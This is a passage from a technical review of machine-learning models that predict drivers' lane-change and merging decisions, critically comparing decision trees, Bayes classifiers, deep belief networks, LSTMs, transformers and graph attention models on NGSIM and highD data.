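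Distance is a weighted sum of squared differences, with weights taken from a linear support vector machine. The weights are 0.724 for $\Delta V_{\text{lead}}$, 0.245 for $\Delta V_{\text{lag}}$, 0.029 for $D_{\text{lead}}$, 0.0012 for $D_{\text{lag}}$ and 0.0005 for $S$. If the inputs are in metres and seconds, a difference of 1 m/s in $\Delta V_{\text{lead}}$ counts as much as 5 m of lead gap or about 25 m of lag gap. Edara and colleagues conclude that the speed difference to the leader matters most and the position along the lane least. The weights alone are poor evidence for that ranking. Gaps vary by tens of metres and relative speeds by only a few metres per second, so the weight per metre would be small in any case. The decision tree is better evidence, because units do not affect it and it also first splits on $\Delta V_{\text{lead}}$.

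### The decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold, until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that carries an answer. Training chooses the questions by how well they separate the two classes. The impurity of a group of examples is

$$I=-\sum_i P_i\log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of class $i$. An even mixture has an impurity of 1, and a group with 97% non-merges has one of about 0.2. At each step the algorithm tries every candidate threshold on every input and keeps the one that lowers impurity most. Dou (2019), in *Driver Behaviour Prediction Models Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Statistical Modeling*, objects that decision trees have no consistent standard for choosing thresholds, but this one is explicit.

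The algorithm stopped splitting a group once more than 90% of it belonged to one class, which produced a tree with 62 leaves. A tree that large starts to fit accidents of the training sample. Edara and colleagues pruned it by minimising

$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's error rate on the training data, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is a penalty per leaf. Raising $\alpha$ from zero gave a sequence of 16 trees, each a cut-down version of the one before, ending with a single leaf. The tree with 18 leaves made the fewest errors on data that had not been used to grow it.

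For example, a car might be 150 m along the merge lane, travelling at 12 m/s. In the target lane, the leader is 10 m ahead at 9 m/s and the follower is 3 m behind.

1. Is $\Delta V_{\text{lead}}$ at least −2.7 m/s? It is −3, so no.
2. Is the lead gap at least 8.9 m? Yes.
3. Is the car at least 138.7 m along the merge lane? Yes.
4. Is the lag gap at least 0.8 m? Yes, so the answer is "merge".

With a lead gap of 8 m, the tree would have stopped at the second question and predicted "non-merge". Edara and colleagues attribute the third question to drivers becoming more aggressive as the lane runs out. A rule like this is easy to check against experience, but some of the others are based on little data, as eight of the 18 leaves contain seven or fewer training examples.

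### Advice only when both agree

The combined system advises a merge only if the Bayes classifier and the decision tree both output "merge". Edara and colleagues call this majority voting, but with only two classifiers, either one can block a merge recommendation.

The training set contained about four-fifths of the US-101 observations, and the validation set contained the rest, 73 non-merges and 56 merges. All the I-80 observations went into the test set.

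| Share classified correctly | US-101 validation | I-80 test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, non-merges | 82.2% | 79.5% | −2.7 |
| Bayes classifier, merges | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Decision tree, non-merges | 89.0% | 84.3% | −4.7 |
| Decision tree, merges | 85.7% | 80.8% | −4.9 |
| Combined, non-merges | not reported | 94.3% | – |
| Combined, merges | not reported | 79.3% | – |

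The Bayes classifier's score barely changed, while the tree's fell by about five points, though even that drop could be due to chance. With 73 non-merges in the validation set, each one changes the score by 1.4 points, and the standard error on a score of 89% is nearly 4 points. The data were also split by observation rather than by driver, which may have inflated the US-101 scores and made the drop look too large.

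None of these changes measures a transfer gap, because nobody trained the same models on I-80, where merges may be harder to classify. The combined system has no US-101 score, so its 94.3% and 79.3% measure how well it did on a new freeway but not how much its performance dropped from US-101.

The veto greatly reduced errors on non-merges. On I-80 the Bayes classifier wrongly predicted a merge about 94 times and the tree about 72 times, but they made the same mistake only 26 times. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 15. It is larger presumably because both models use the same five inputs and training examples. The combined system correctly predicted 165 merges, so about one in seven of its merge predictions came when the driver did not merge.

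### Which data set the size of the tree?

The 2013 report says that the 18-leaf tree had the lowest error on "testing data", and elsewhere it uses "test data" to mean the I-80 data. *Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Modeling Dynamic Traffic Behavior at Bottlenecks* (Hou, 2014), a dissertation, covers the same experiment. Its methods chapter says that the validation sample determines the tree's size, but its results chapter again refers to "testing data".

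The methods chapter is probably right that the tree's size was chosen on the US-101 data, since a validation set is normally used for this. If so, the tree's US-101 scores are slightly too good, because it was the best of 16 trees on those observations, and some of the five-point drop is not due to the change of freeway. If the size was chosen on the I-80 data, the I-80 scores are too good and the test was not fully blind. Either way, the effect is probably a few points at most, but the drop is only about five.

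The Bayes classifier has a smaller problem of the same kind. Edara and colleagues tried four versions of the formula for its distance weights and kept the one with the "best model performance", but did not say which data they used to measure it.

### The price of a wrong "merge"

Edara and colleagues raised $C$ in the Bayes half of the system because a wrong "merge" could send a driver into another car, while a wrong "non-merge" means a missed chance to move over. The last two columns show their percentages as numbers of observations on I-80.

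| Cost ratio $C$ | Non-merges correct | Merges correct | Wrong "merge" | Missed merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 79.3% | 26 | 43 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 73.6% | 21 | 55 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 49.5% | 15 | 105 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 removes 11 wrong "merge" predictions but adds 62 missed merges, so the system misses half of the merges that drivers made.

If a wrong "merge" is five times as bad as a missed one, and so counts as five errors, the weighted error total is 173 with $C=1$, 160 with $C=2$ and 180 with $C=5$. The best setting is 2 rather than 5 because the tree's veto has already made the system cautious before the weighting is applied. On these counts, $C=5$ is better than $C=2$ only if a wrong "merge" is more than about eight times as bad as a missed one.

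How bad this is depends on what happens next. A crash is far worse than eight short delays, but many of the 26 wrong answers may have been for safe gaps that the driver chose not to take. Edara and colleagues say missed merges have no effect on safety. That is reasonable near the start of the lane, where another gap may open a second later, but near the end, a driver who keeps being told to wait may have to stop and then join moving traffic from a standstill. According to Dou, delayed merges can also cause traffic jams.

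### The logit model's strange failure

For comparison, Edara and colleagues fitted a binary logit model, a standard tool in traffic research, to the same US-101 data. It converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability:

$$P(\text{merge})=\frac{e^{y}}{1+e^{y}},$$

$$y=1.967+0.163\,\Delta V_{\text{lead}}+0.070\,\Delta V_{\text{lag}}+0.061\,D_{\text{lead}}+0.003\,D_{\text{lag}}-0.004\,S.$$

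On I-80, the model classified 95.7% of merges correctly but only 20.9% of non-merges. Hou reports an overall accuracy of 44.2%, well below the 69% that a model would get by always predicting "non-merge".

The logit model has no validation score, so it may have done just as badly on US-101. The published coefficients make that a real possibility. They give an 88% probability of merging for a car at the start of the lane, travelling at the same speed as its neighbours and with no gap in front or behind. A logit model fitted in the usual way should give probabilities that average out to the share of merges in its training data, here about 46%. It is hard to see how this equation could do so with realistic gaps and speeds. A mistake in the units or in the definition of $S$ would explain it, and Hou's dissertation defines $S$ as the distance to the end of the lane in one place and from its beginning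 in another. The 20.9% is therefore weak evidence about transfer and about whether classifiers beat logit models. Edara and colleagues say that a more advanced model of the same family might do better.

### Other classifiers on the same two freeways

Hou also trained two models that combine many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the data, considers a random selection of inputs at each split and takes the majority vote of the trees. AdaBoost grows its trees one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees misclassified. With 150 trees each, the two models classified 88.3% and 88.9% of the I-80 observations correctly, compared with 83.2% for the single tree. Both correctly identified 89.4% of merges, ten percentage points more than the combined system, but they wrongly predicted a merge 56 and 52 times, about twice as often as that system.

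Hou, Edara and Sun (2015) report in *Situation assessment and decision making for lane change assistance using ensemble learning* that both methods gave fewer false positives than the Bayes and tree combination. This is the opposite of the dissertation's result, so the inputs, data or settings must have changed between the two experiments.

*Lane changing prediction at highway lane drops using support vector machine* (Dou, Yan and Feng, 2016) combined a support vector machine with a small neural network, using similar inputs from the same two freeways. The combination scored 94% on non-merges and 78% on merges, nearly the same as the Bayes and tree combination. Dou's later neural network scored 97.7% on non-merges and 96.3% on merges. Dou says it was evaluated on data from both freeways, which could mean that the two datasets were mixed before training, so the higher scores are not evidence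 of better transfer.

### How far apart the two freeways are

| | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | June 2005, morning | April 2005, afternoon |
| Mean speed, first to last 15 minutes | 45 to 35 km/h | 36 to 28 km/h |
| Flow, vehicles per hour | 8,612 to 7,604 | 8,144 to 7,048 |
| Merges among the observations | 46% | 31% |

NGSIM filmed the two Californian sites two months apart and extracted the trajectories with the same software, so any systematic measurement errors are likely to appear in both datasets. Each recording covers 45 minutes in which congestion builds up and then persists. Traffic on I-80 was 7 to 10 km/h slower, the road has a carpool lane, and drivers there merged in a smaller share of the sampled seconds. The test shows that a merging model can transfer from one congested freeway to another with little loss of performance. This is stronger evidence of generalisation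 than a random split of one recording could give, but the two sites are similar.

Some of what the model learned may depend on local habits. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), drivers at busy merges often cooperate, and simulations that ignore this tend to predict too much congestion. A driver may accept a 3 m lag gap because the follower is making room, but the five inputs reflect this only once the follower has slowed down. The same gap could be a bad one where drivers cooperate less. The threshold of 138.7 m along the merge lane also suits only lanes of roughly similar length.

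Faster traffic would cause a more serious problem, because the inputs include relative speeds but not the car's own speed. One of the tree's rules outputs "merge" when the car is at most 2.7 m/s faster than the leader, the lead gap is at least 7.6 m and the lag gap is at least 2.4 m. Drivers merge into such gaps in traffic moving at 35 km/h. The tree would give the same output at 100 km/h, when a car covers 2.4 m in less than a tenth of a second.

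## The deep belief network of 2019 and the reasons given for deep learning

The merging model trained in Los Angeles combined two simple classifiers. *A data-driven lane-changing model based on deep learning* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2019) instead used a deep belief network, a neural network that learns intermediate features from the data one layer at a time. The network outputs "change" or "keep". *A Review of Data-Driven Lane-Changing Decision Modeling for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fan, He and colleagues) lists its inputs as the car's speed, its speed relative to nearby vehicles and its distances from them. The list does not include the car's own sideways drift, so an automated vehicle could use such a network to make its own decisions.

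A separate LSTM network (long short-term memory, a design that carries information from one time step to the next) predicts the car's position as it changes lanes. Xie and colleagues scored its predictions by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded positions.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Each layer of a deep belief network is first trained as a restricted Boltzmann machine. This has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units, which come to detect patterns in the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but no unit connects to another of its own kind. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives each combination of states an energy:

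$$E(v,h)=-\sum_i a_i v_i-\sum_j b_j h_j-\sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij}$$

Here $v_i$ and $h_j$ are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The biases $a_i$ and $b_j$ make a unit more or less likely to be on whatever the others do, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between two units. The probability of a combination is

$$p(v,h)=\frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over all combinations, so low energy means high probability.

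Suppose one visible unit is on when the left lane is faster and another is on when that lane has room ahead. Both have a bias of 0. A single hidden unit with a bias of −2 connects to each with a weight of 2.

| Left lane faster | Room ahead | Energy, hidden unit off | Energy, hidden unit on | Probability of this pair of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 2 | 8% |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 15% |
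| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | −2 | 62% |

With both weights at zero, each pair of inputs would have a probability of 25%. The hidden unit lets the machine represent traffic in which the two conditions usually occur together. Given the inputs, the unit turns on with probability

$$p(h_j=1\mid v)=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which is 88% when both inputs are on, 50% when one is and 12% when neither is. The same formula, with $a_i$ in place of $b_j$, gives the probability of each visible unit from the hidden ones.

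Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the recorded examples more probable. Doing this exactly would require a very long run of sampling back and forth between the two layers. The usual shortcut is contrastive divergence, from Hinton's *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*:

1. Set the visible units to a training example.
2. Compute each hidden unit's probability and turn it on or off at random accordingly.
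3. Compute new values for the visible units from those hidden states. This is the reconstruction.
4. Compute the hidden probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.

Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\varepsilon\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\big),$$

where the brackets stand for averages over the training examples and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an example with both inputs on. The hidden probability is 0.88. If the hidden unit turns on, each visible unit has a reconstructed value of 0.88, and the new hidden probability is 0.82. Both weights rise by 0.1 × (0.88 − 0.88 × 0.82), or about 0.016. If the next example is a faster lane with no room ahead, and the hidden unit again turns on, the weight for "faster" falls by about 0.02 and the weight for "room ahead"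 by about 0.07. Examples that fit the pattern strengthen it and exceptions weaken it.

These steps use no labels, so the machine learns which traffic situations are common but not what drivers did in them. Hinton finds that the rule works well, although it only crudely approximates the correct gradient. Speeds and gaps are continuous, so a lane-change model has to rescale them or use a variant of the machine with Gaussian visible units.

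### Stacking, pre-training and fine-tuning

A single restricted Boltzmann machine learns only simple patterns. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, showed how to stack several. They trained the first machine on the data, froze its weights, used the activity of its hidden units as training data for the second, and so on. In the lane-change example, the second machine could learn that the pattern "faster lane with room" often occurs with "slow vehicle ahead".

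Their network for recognising handwritten digits had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. It misread 1.25% of 10,000 test images, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.5% for the best ordinary neural networks not specially designed for the task. The more important result was a fast way to train a network with many layers.

To turn the stack into a classifier, engineers add an output layer and run the network in one direction only. With two hidden layers and a list of inputs $x$, this gives

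$$h^{(1)}=\sigma\big(b^{(1)}+W^{(1)}x\big),\qquad h^{(2)}=\sigma\big(b^{(2)}+W^{(2)}h^{(1)}\big),$$

$$P(\text{change})=\sigma\big(c+u\cdot h^{(2)}\big).$$

Pre-training supplies the matrices $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ and their biases. The output weights $u$ and the constant $c$ are new. Fine-tuning then uses the labels for the first time. If the driver changed lanes and the network gave that a probability of only 0.3, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability.

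In the Nobel lecture *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) says that a network that starts this way learns faster than one that starts from random weights, and generalises better because most of its learning comes from correlations in the data rather than from labels. The gain in generalisation is probably smaller for lane changes than for photographs, which people have to label by hand. A program can label a trajectory by checking whether the vehicle crossed a line, so labelled examples are not especially scarce.

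In the lecture, "generalises" also has a narrower meaning than transfer to a new road. A network pre-trained on congested traffic learns how speeds and gaps are related in congestion. That should help with other cars in the same congestion, but there is no reason to expect it to help on a free-flowing motorway, where the relationship is different.

### 2,198 cases from NGSIM

Xie and colleagues used 1,078 lane changes and 1,120 cases of lane keeping from NGSIM. According to Huang and colleagues, the sample includes only cars in lanes 1 to 4 that were recorded for more than ten seconds, and excludes vehicles that changed lanes more than once or crossed several lanes.

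These filters make the task easier than real driving. NGSIM numbers its lanes from the left, so keeping only lanes 1 to 4 removes the lanes nearest the ramps, where most mandatory changes happen. The network was therefore trained mainly on single, discretionary changes by cars. The filters also help by allowing at most one lane change per vehicle, so the same driver's changes cannot appear in both the training and test sets.

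Fan and colleagues give the network's accuracy as "up to 99.32%", or one error in about 147 cases. If Xie and colleagues held back a fifth of the data for testing, that would be three errors, so few that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. The words "up to" also suggest that this was the best of several results.

The sample contains almost equal numbers of changes and non-changes, so precision would be lower on the road, where lane changes are rarer. If the network misjudges 0.68% of each kind, its precision is 0.88 when 50 of every 1,000 windows contain a lane change and 0.60 when 10 do. Most of the classifiers described so far would have far lower precision at these rates.

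Xie and colleagues compared the deep belief network with simpler models. Huang and colleagues report that these were a logit model and an ordinary neural network trained by backpropagation, and that the deep belief network was substantially better. Fan and colleagues agree about the neural network but describe the other model as rule-based. Neither review gives the simpler models' scores, so the reviews don't show how large the advantage was. Unless the two neural networks had the same layers and differed only in their starting weights, even a large advantage over the ordinary network would not show that pre-training helped.

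A sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output responds to each input, showed that the network's decision depended most on the relative position of the preceding vehicle in the target lane. This broadly agrees with the merging model, in which the speed of that vehicle mattered most. The vehicle's position determines how far the car can advance in the new lane and whether it can enter safely. Drivers may weigh the inputs differently from the network, however. Gaps and speeds vary together in congested traffic, so a network can rely on one input where drivers respond to another.

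There is no sign that Xie and colleagues tested the network on a road absent from training. Their abstract names NGSIM as the source of both the training and test data, and neither review mentions a test elsewhere. The 99.32% is therefore evidence of accuracy in familiar traffic. The older merging model's scores look much worse, but they come from a freeway its designers had kept out of training.

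Researchers can make the test stricter even within NGSIM. *NOVA* (2026), a study that searches for lane-change formulas, split 3,060 drivers into training and test groups and scored its models on 502 drivers absent from the training data. This tests whether a model works for new drivers, though still on the same two freeways.

### The case against classical models

Huang and colleagues place the 2019 network in a three-stage history, which they based on the keywords of 343 papers in the Web of Science database.

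| Period | Prominent methods | Main interests |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Support vector machines, hidden Markov models | Recognising lane-change decisions, differences in driving style |
| 2018–2021 | Deep learning, reinforcement learning | Extracting features from complex traffic scenes |
| 2022–2024 | Refinements of the methods of 2018–2021 | Interaction between vehicles, adaptability, effects on traffic flow |

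Keywords show which methods researchers were writing about, but not which ones worked best. The starting date also excludes earlier work. Deep neural networks were largely new to the field in 2018, but Fan and colleagues list a neural network for lane changing from 1994, which classified 70% of cases correctly, and another from 2014, which predicted changes to the left with 94.6% accuracy.

Huang and colleagues give three reasons for moving on from classical models. The first is that these models are poor at extracting features from a traffic scene. Zhao, Gong and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Speed and steering angle prediction for intelligent vehicles* (2017), which used a deep belief network to predict how drivers steer and choose their speed. They attributed the poor adaptability of earlier methods to features selected by people, and reported that their network needed much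 less modification for different driving scenarios. This is a practical advantage, but it does not show that the network can work in a new place without modification.

Learned features also cannot make up for a missing input. A deep network given the merging model's five inputs would still lack the car's own speed.

The second reason is that classical models cannot represent complicated relationships among many inputs. This is true of the Gaussian mixture that became less accurate on highD when it was given data on neighbouring vehicles. It is less convincing as a general rule, because decision trees improved with the same data, and a support vector machine with a radial kernel can fit a very intricate boundary if it has enough examples.

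The third reason Huang and colleagues give for deep learning is that classical models generalise poorly. They write that these models perform worse in new lane-changing scenarios, but they cite no transfer test. They cite the merging model but leave out its test on a second freeway, where the scores of its two classifiers changed little. That test was mild, but it is direct evidence about generalisation, and it does not show the failure they describe.

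The second and third reasons are also in tension. Extra capacity lets a model fit real patterns that a simpler one would miss, but it also lets the model fit patterns specific to one place, such as how closely drivers follow each other on one freeway.

Later in the survey, Huang and colleagues list three limitations of deep models: "poor performance in unencountered driving scenarios", weak causal reasoning and a lack of interpretability. They describe data-driven models as having a high ceiling and a low floor. Under ideal conditions the models decide efficiently, but when the data shift, they become less accurate and change lanes at the wrong moments.

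Some of the deep models in the survey include extra parts for adapting to new traffic. One retrains its decision model on new samples collected while driving. Another adds a decision threshold to an LSTM network and keeps re-estimating the threshold from recent traffic, which helps most where the LSTM adapts poorly by itself. These additions would be unnecessary if depth alone made a model adaptable.

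Two of the survey's four authors, Dong-Fan Xie and Zhengbing He, also wrote the 2019 paper, which the survey credits with pioneering deep learning for lane-change decisions. Their praise of the paper is not independent, but their account of the weaknesses of deep models is more credible because they build such models. That account also removes generalisation as a reason to prefer deep models, unless someone can show that they lose less accuracy than classical models in the same new place. The remaining reasons are that deep models can learn features and handle many inputs, which could still be useful on familiar roads.

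### Data, computing and success in other fields

Better data was another reason for the shift. Before the NGSIM trajectories, researchers relied on driving simulators, instrumented cars and measurements taken from video by hand. Fan and colleagues call the release of NGSIM in 2007 a turning point because the data from these older methods was too scarce and inaccurate for models that learn from examples. The highD recordings followed in 2018 and cover nine times the driving distance of NGSIM.

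The 2019 network used the same NGSIM recordings as the classical merging model, and its 2,198 cases were not many more than that model's 1,353 observations, so larger datasets cannot explain its use of deep learning. Even a small network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has about 3,150 weights and biases. A network with more weights and biases than examples can fit many accidental features of its data, which makes the choice of test set especially important.

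Computing power had also become much cheaper. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do quickly. Hinton had already recommended in his guide processing 10 to 100 examples at a time, partly for this reason.

Driving researchers also adopted deep learning because of its results in image classification and speech recognition, according to *A Hybrid Approach for Turning Intention Prediction*. In 2009, two of Hinton's students showed that networks pre-trained with Boltzmann machines recognised fragments of phonemes better than existing methods. Hinton says Google put such systems into production in 2012.

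The comparison with images and speech holds only partly. Useful features of a photograph have to be built from many thousands of pixels that mean little individually, whereas a lane-change model usually starts with a few speeds and distances that are already meaningful. Even a network that receives only positions, such as the LSTM in *Simultaneous modeling of car-following and lane-changing behaviors using deep learning*, starts with a short list of numbers for the six surrounding vehicles. Learned features may still help, especially with sequences, but there is less to discover in such inputs.

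### Why layer-wise pre-training fell out of use

A deep network that starts from badly chosen random weights can learn very slowly, because the error signal fades or grows out of control as it passes back through the layers. Pre-training with stacked restricted Boltzmann machines solved this problem by giving the network better starting weights. Hinton explains that once these machines had shown that deep networks could work, researchers found other ways to set the weights. One is to scale the random values to the size of each layer, which takes a line of code instead of a separate round of training. Hinton calls restricted Boltzmann machines "historical enzymes" because they made the transition to deep learning possible and were then no longer needed.

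They were also awkward to use. Hinton's guide lists seven numerical settings that the user must choose, including the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the size of the initial weights. Kumar's support vector machine had five. Progress is also hard to monitor. The obvious measure is the reconstruction error. Hinton's advice is to "use it but don't trust it", because it can fall while the model is not improving.

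Hinton dates the main period of pre-training with these machines to 2006 to 2011, so the method was already old when Xie and colleagues applied it to lane changes. The later deep models that Huang and colleagues describe mostly use convolutional, recurrent or attention networks. Many are LSTMs, which Xie and colleagues had used only to trace the manoeuvre.

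## Convolutional, recurrent and attention models compared with simpler ones

The networks that succeeded the deep belief network differ mainly in how their units are connected. A convolutional network detects the same small patterns anywhere in its input. A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time and retains information from earlier steps, while an attention network compares every part of the input with every other part. Each design suits data with a certain structure. For lane changes, comparisons on the same data suggest that the match between design and data and the choice of inputs matter more than the number of layers.

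### Convolution: two seconds of driving as a picture

A convolutional network slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, a kernel with weights −1, 0 and 1 applied to the sideways positions 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 m gives 0.1 and then 0.3 m, so it detects drift anywhere in the window. Training sets the weights, and the network needs few of them because it reuses the kernel at every position.

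Zhang and colleagues used convolution to capture driving style. They summarised the last two seconds of each vehicle's motion in a grid. Its eight rows cover the vehicle's sideways and forward position, speed and acceleration, and its distance and time gap to the vehicle ahead. Its seven columns give the mean, standard deviation, median, lower and upper quartiles, minimum and maximum of each quantity. One convolutional network processes the grid of the car deciding whether to change lanes, and another processes the grids of up to seven neighbours, stacked as separate channels. A final network combines both outputs with ten measurements such as gaps and relative speeds.

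On highD, Zhang and colleagues compared how often the complete model and versions trained without some of the grids matched the human driver:

| Grids supplied | All cases | Keep lane | Left change | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own and neighbours' | 98.66% | 98.91% | 96.73% | 96.79% |
| Own only | 95.12% | 94.80% | 95.33% | 99.29% |
| Neighbours' only | 87.54% | 88.20% | 85.98% | 79.64% |
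| None | 83.61% | 84.10% | 81.78% | 78.21% |

These scores imply that about 12% of the test cases were lane changes. In 1,000 test cases, the model without grids would raise about 140 false alarms and the complete model about 10.

Most of the improvement comes from the car's own grid, which includes its sideways position, speed and acceleration, although Zhang and colleagues credit driving style. The two seconds end one second before the labelled start of the movement but may still include the start of a drift, which an automated vehicle could not use to make its own decision. The random split may also have helped, since the grids of one lane-keeping vehicle will look alike from slice to slice. That would mainly raise the score for lane keeping, so it cannot fully explain why recognition of lane changes rose from about 80% to 97%.

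When the complete model misjudged a lane change, it always chose to keep the lane. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a "conservative driver". Some of these errors are probably unavoidable, because two drivers in the same situation can choose differently. In other cases, the model's choice may have been better than the driver's. By the study's time-to-collision measure, 41.4% of the lane changes that drivers made but the model would not have made the vehicle behind in the new lane less safe, compared with 31.4% of the changes the model agreed with.

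A kernel works best when neighbouring cells are related, as they are in a photograph. In Zhang's grid the order of rows and columns is arbitrary, so swapping the median with the maximum would change which values the kernel combines without changing the information. Mozaffari, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems*, instead gave their convolutional network a picture of the vehicles and lane markings from above. The picture is centred on the vehicle whose behaviour the network predicts, and its sideways scale is four times finer than its forward one. An attention mechanism gives more weight to whichever quarter of the surroundings is most informative. The network predicts lane changes up to 5.2 seconds ahead, early enough to precede the manoeuvre, which takes three to five seconds.

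### Memory: the LSTM

An ordinary network receives the whole observation window as one long list. An LSTM reads it step by step and updates a memory $s_t$ as it goes:

$$s_t=f_t\,s_{t-1}+i_t\,c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(s_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is new information from the latest measurements and $h_t$ is the output. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much of the memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The network computes them from the latest measurements and its previous output. Suppose the memory is 0.2, and the network keeps 90% of it and adds half of a new value of 0.6. The memory rises to 0.48, and another identical step raises it to 0.73. The effect of a steady drift therefore accumulates, while that of a single noisy reading fades.

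In *Machine Learning-Based Vehicle Intention Trajectory Recognition and Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Huo and colleagues (2024) describe an LSTM whose twelve inputs cover the car's own movement, whether there is a lane on each side, and the distances to six neighbouring vehicles. They trained it on the last eight minutes of each ten-minute NGSIM sequence and tested it on the first two.

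| Share classified correctly | Left change | Keep lane | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.9% | 82.9% | 63.7% |
| Ordinary neural network | 84.6% | 83.8% | 79.7% |
| LSTM | 87.4% | 85.3% | 85.8% |

Most of the gain on lane changes comes from replacing logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, with an ordinary neural network. The LSTM adds another three to six points. The labels cover the whole manoeuvre, so these scores largely measure how well the models recognise a change already under way. The table also warrants some caution, because the paper's introduction gives 98.66% as the result Zhang and colleagues obtained with a different model on different data.

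Researchers still use LSTMs. Abouras and Elias (2026), in *From Observation to Prediction*, trained one for the motorway ramps in exiD, predicting up to four seconds ahead.

### Attention: the transformer

A transformer has no running memory. It takes in all the time steps together and lets each one draw on all the others. For every step it computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It then compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to use:

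$$\text{attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the latest moment matches three earlier moments with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A moment from two seconds ago can therefore receive more weight than the most recent one. Because the calculation ignores order, the transformer also adds a signal to each step to mark its position in time.

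De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, compared an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer on highD. Each received 36 measurements of a vehicle and up to eight neighbours, and had to predict whether the vehicle would cross into another lane within a set time. The researchers built three versions of each network and gave them one, two or three seconds of history. The best accuracies were:

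| Crossing within | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 95.7% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 4 s | 89.8% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| 5 s | 85.3% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 81.4% | 83.1% | 85.2% |

Each figure is the best of nine test results, which overstates how well all three networks perform. The horizon affects the results far more than the architecture does. Going from three seconds to six lowers each network's score by 12 to 14 points, while the best and worst networks differ by only two to four points at any one horizon. "Within 3 s" includes crossings half a second away, so it is an easier task than predicting a crossing exactly three seconds ahead.

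The LSTMs in this comparison were tiny. Going by the published layer sizes, the smallest had 334 weights and biases and passed a single number to its output layer. It still reached 95.7% at three seconds with two seconds of history, while a four-layer transformer with more than 300,000 weights and biases reached 96.9% on the same test cases. The small LSTM did almost as well presumably because a car about to cross the line is already drifting towards it. The transformer's lead over the LSTM is larger at six seconds, when this drift is fainter and the surrounding traffic may matter more.

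Extra layers did not help consistently. The one-layer transformer did better on average than the four-layer one, and a two-layer LSTM did better than the three-layer one. De Cristofaro and colleagues divided the samples at random, so all these models were tested on roads that also appeared in their training data. A related study, *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025), covers drivers from two places.

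### Graphs: DSiGAT

Most lane-change models make predictions for one vehicle and treat the others as background. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) presents DSiGAT, which predicts the manoeuvre and path of up to six vehicles at once. It represents traffic as a graph in which each vehicle is a node and an edge connects any two vehicles that are in the same or neighbouring lanes and less than 100 m apart. Each node holds the vehicle's speed, acceleration, movement and lane, and each edge holds the gap, sideways offset, relative speed and approximate time to collision.

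DSiGAT builds such a graph ten times a second over three seconds. In each one, it updates the description $h_i$ of vehicle $i$ using its neighbours $j$:

$$h_i'=\text{ReLU}\Big(W_s h_i+\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_m[h_j,\,g_{ij}]\Big).$$

Here $g_{ij}$ describes the edge between the two vehicles, $W_s$ and $W_m$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 over the neighbours, so a car closing in from behind can count for more than one that is falling back. After three rounds of updates, each vehicle's representation also includes information from its neighbours' neighbours. A second attention step then picks out the most informative moments of the three seconds.

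DSiGAT scored 90.1% on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101, the two NGSIM freeways. Asamoah and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but in every row of their results the figure equals the average of the three F1 scores, which is the macro F1. They kept all windows from each vehicle in the same part of the data, a stricter split than Zhang and colleagues used.

They also built the model up piece by piece and reported the average F1 over both freeways:

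| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's own history only | 61.8% |
| + surrounding vehicles | 67.7% |
| + graph | 74.6% |
| + gaps, relative speeds and time to collision on the edges | 80.2% |
| + attention | 85.7% |
| + manoeuvre-specific path prediction | 88.6% |
| + penalty for predicted paths that collide | 90.5% |

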